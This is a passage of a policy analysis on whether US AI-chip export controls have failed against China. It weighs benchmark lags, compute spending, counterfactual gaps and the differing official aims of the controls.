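Only one version of the fast-follower reading gives the controls any credit, so the fall to 41% isn't necessarily good news for their supporters. Suppose that each of the four hypotheses starts at 25%, and that both versions of each reading make the evidence as likely as that reading does in the example. Belief in scarce compute and belief in an ordinary follower's lag then both rise to 29%.

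Even if compute is scarce, the controls may not be the main reason. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the scarcity to both the controls and a shortage of capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of about nine times as much per company. The gap in private AI investment is larger still, with $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), though these figures exclude Chinese government funding.

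AI Futures Project estimates that the controls make compute 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and it cites reports that those companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Together, these figures imply that Chinese companies could buy about 16% as much compute as American companies, compared with 25% if they paid American prices. By this rough estimate, lower spending would explain more of the difference in compute than the controls do.

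However, the controls may also contribute to the lower spending, since a company has little reason to raise money for chips it can't buy. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips.

Talent and data could also matter. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Interconnects expects closed labs to gain from watching how customers use their agents on real work. That would help companies with many paying users, whatever chips their rivals have.

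### The gap that would exist without controls

The quantity that would settle the dispute is simple to write down:

effect of the controls = lag with controls - lag without controls

Benchmark scores can show how far Chinese labs trail under export controls, but not where they would be without them. Suppose the lag is seven months. If the labs would have trailed by seven months anyway, the controls have had no effect on the lag. If they would have trailed by two months, the controls added five months, and if they would have led by three, the controls added ten.

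In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Christopher Miller asks what would have happened to Chinese chipmaking without the controls. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest circuits. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first one in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. Miller thinks SMIC would probably have bought many more and become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips.

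He judges AI models differently. He finds Chinese and American models fairly evenly matched on benchmarks and concludes that the chip controls "have not seriously slowed" Chinese models. That would follow if Chinese labs could at best have matched American labs without the controls. But if they would have taken the lead, the controls have had a large effect even if scores are now equal.

Comparing the gap before and after the controls would help, but Epoch AI's series of Chinese and American models starts in 2023, after the first rule. Its longest lag, 14 months, was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, two months before that rule. The controls may have slowed the Chinese response to GPT-4, but they can't explain why OpenAI was already ahead.

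The controls also took effect gradually. The H800 stayed legal until October 2023, although RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says the Commerce Department recognized its mistake within a month. Chinese labs could therefore buy a chip close to the H100 for most of the first year in Epoch AI's series. They kept using those chips after the ban, so a new rule might not cause a visible break on the date it takes effect.

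While the gap was narrowing, labs also learned to train reasoning models, investment soared, and Chinese developers collected answers from American models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 export controls, Chinese research shifted toward methods that save compute. If the controls caused that shift, they both slowed Chinese labs and pushed them to become more efficient, and the benchmark gap reflects only the net effect.

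Jin and colleagues also compared the two countries around major US policy events. They counted forks, which are copies of a software project that programmers make to change it. Weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The American comparison group makes this stronger evidence than the Chinese trend alone. But the researchers claim only an association, and forks measure interest in open software, not the quality of the best model.

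The French company Mistral AI is another useful comparison because it is a follower that faces no chip controls. In Epoch AI's data, its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 134.9 on the capability index, compared with 139.3 for DeepSeek R1, released almost four months earlier. Medium 3 was a mid-sized model without R1's training in reasoning, so the comparison isn't even. Mistral is also short of compute by the standards of the leading American labs, for reasons unrelated to American export rules. Still, its example shows that a company with free access to the best chips can trail those labs by more than DeepSeek did.

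Like the benchmark gap, the compute gap can be the same size for different reasons. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, models the ratio of American to Chinese compute under two policies. If the United States lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to 5 or 3 by 2030, depending on China's own chip production. If the United States enforces strict controls instead, the ratio doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027, then reaches 17 by 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly or falls to 5 if it grows fast. A fivefold American advantage in 2030 could therefore follow from either policy.

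### How each side can explain any result

Without the missing number, both sides can explain almost any gap. The Asia Society, a New York policy institute, has published essays reaching both conclusions. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, a shorter lag than any on Epoch AI's scale. It doubts that denying compute can preserve a lead, because the gap narrowed while Washington was tightening the controls. *America's Technology Siege Is Working* accepts that Chinese labs have built globally competitive models with a fraction of America's compute, but argues that they lack the chips to serve those models to the world. The essays also disagree on whether policy was tightening, since the second describes 14 months of significant loosening.

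The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* treats a Chinese success as a reason for more controls. This can make sense if the success exposed a leak in the controls, but a supporter who also treats every Chinese failure as proof that the controls work has ruled out any evidence against them.

Critics can also fit either result to their view, calling a narrow gap proof of failure and attributing a wide one to faster progress in America. The second explanation might be right. Epoch AI expects leading labs to speed up their own research by running more copies of their best models, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. The gap could also narrow because American labs slowed down. Rhodium Group notes that Anthropic wants speed limits on frontier development and regards tighter controls on China as a condition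 for them.

Predictions made in advance would limit this freedom only if they were precise. *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026* (Xu, 2024), a forecast from October 2024, gives a year in its title but no measure. On Epoch AI's scale, the gap in points grew until May 2026 and then shrank when Kimi K3 came out, so either side could claim to be right. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow "much" in the next two to three years. K3 cut the lag by 2.6 months that July, but more than half of that gain had been lost by September.

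Sentinel, a forecasting group, gives a 73% chance that a Chinese model will score at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by March 2027. Anyone can check that forecast, but it barely helps decide between the readings, because nearly everyone expects Chinese labs to reach that level eventually. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months. Epoch AI measured lags of four to 14 months between 2023 and 2025, so a nine-month lag would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

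A prediction is useful when the two sides disagree about it. Suppose that strict enforcement doubles the compute ratio to 12, as in Rhodium Group's scenario. Someone who blames scarce compute might then give an 80% chance to an average lag of more than nine months in 2028, while someone who thinks any follower would lag might give it 30%. These numbers are again illustrative. Starting from even odds, a lag of more than nine months would raise belief in scarce compute to 73% and a shorter one would lower it to 22%, so either result would shift belief far more than another close leaderboard would.

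The November 2026 rule on foreign data centers may make it possible to tell the readings apart. If scarce compute causes the lag, Chinese labs that rent chips abroad should fall behind their own earlier trends after the rule takes full effect in February. Tencent and Alibaba should fall behind less, because they have approval to import large numbers of chips. If chips matter little, or if every follower lags by about the same amount, neither effect should appear. If labs can get restricted chips despite the controls, any slowdown should be brief.

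Funding shortages could also confound this test. In mid-2026, Interconnects predicted that Chinese open-weight labs might run short of funding as early as that year, with effects on their models three to nine months later. A slowdown at Moonshot in 2027 could therefore come from a lack of money or a lack of chips, and analysts would need to track each lab's finances as well as its chips.

### What "failing" means

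Whether the export controls have failed depends on their aim, and officials have given several. As Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo said they were meant to "stop China from developing frontier artificial intelligence models", a statement that confused the industry, according to The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls*. The Diplomat (2025) quotes a looser aim, "maintaining as large of a lead as possible". GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the purpose as keeping the technology from foreign military use. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* adds the aim of stopping China from making its own advanced chips and the equipment for them.

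| Aim | What would measure success | What close scores show |
|---|---|---|
| Stop China from building frontier models | Whether Chinese models reach the frontier | That the controls have failed, or nearly |
| Keep the American lead as large as possible | The lead compared with the lead without controls | Little |
| Keep advanced chips from China's military | The chips its military has | Nothing |
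| Hold back China's chip industry | Its output of advanced chips | Nothing |
| Limit how widely China can use and sell AI | Its total compute and its services abroad | Almost nothing |

People can reach different verdicts on the export controls from the same facts, depending on which aim they judge them by. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, rejects the claim that the controls have failed to stop Chinese frontier models. It says they raise China's costs, delay its progress, and are meant to keep American AI from the Chinese military. If that was always the aim, the benchmark gap is mostly irrelevant. But someone who took Raimondo at her word can fairly complain that supporters have lowered the standard.

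In July 2025, Miller judged the controls by three standards and got different results. He found that they had little effect on the quality of Chinese models but had badly hurt Chinese chipmaking. The US Commerce Secretary expected Huawei to make only 200,000 AI chips that year, whereas China had reportedly imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips legally in 2024. Miller knew of only one announced deal for Huawei's AI chips outside China, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted the announcement.

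A benchmark measures the best performance of one model, not how many copies of it a country can run or how many experiments its labs can run. Pre-training Kimi K3 would take about 275,000 chip-days, according to the estimate in the previous section. Suppose two countries each train such a model and get identical scores, but one has a total of 1 million chip-days and the other has 10 million. After training, the first country has 725,000 chip-days left for experiments and customers, and the second has 9.7 million, about 13 times as many.

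America's hardware lead over China may be growing. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the ratio could reach 17 in 2027. Asia Society reports that Zhipu AI had to cap daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their earlier level because its servers couldn't handle the demand.

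Compute totals can also mislead because they include chips that nobody is using. Miller cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might have been idle, partly because state-owned companies ran their data centers badly. If that was true, better management could have given Chinese users far more AI without more chips. He found no clear evidence at the time that a chip shortage was delaying the use of AI in China.

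A bill that Representative Greg Stanton introduced in April 2026 would make the government assess the aims separately. According to congress.wiki's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026), the State Department would have to publish figures on how the controls affect China's military, industry and AI, as well as American competitiveness, within 360 days of the bill becoming law. Congress had taken no further action by the site's last update. The department would still have to estimate what China would have achieved without the controls.

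### When convergence does count against the controls

Convergence counts against people who predicted the opposite, as quite a few did. According to Lawfare, some observers had expected Chinese companies to be far behind by the time DeepSeek released R1, after more than two years of controls. Amodei and Lambert had also expected the American advantage to grow. Someone who thought convergence only 30% likely under working controls can't raise that figure to 80% after seeing it happen. If the worked example uses 30%, convergence raises the belief that the controls are failing from 50% to 75%.

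If the most ambitious aim of the controls was to keep Chinese labs from building anything as good as Kimi K3, they failed, whether Moonshot succeeded through smuggled chips, rented chips or better methods. The true gap may be somewhat larger because some American models have been withheld, but it is hardly large enough to change that conclusion.

Close scores also limit how much the controls can have slowed China's best models. If Chinese labs would not have taken the lead without controls, the controls can account for at most the whole lag. K3's lag at release was 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's hypothetical follower needs three of those months for training, which leaves a little over two months for the controls, money, talent and data combined. The longer lags on private tests would leave more months for these factors to explain.

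Supporters can reply that Chinese labs would otherwise have led, but they would need evidence for that. They can also argue that a few months are worth having. Rhodium Group describes this as the view of Anthropic and many China hawks, who think AI may soon be able to build its own successors. On that view, a short lead at the right moment could become decisive. If AI improves itself only gradually, a two-month delay matters much less. Benchmark scores can help estimate the delay, but its value depends on how AI develops.
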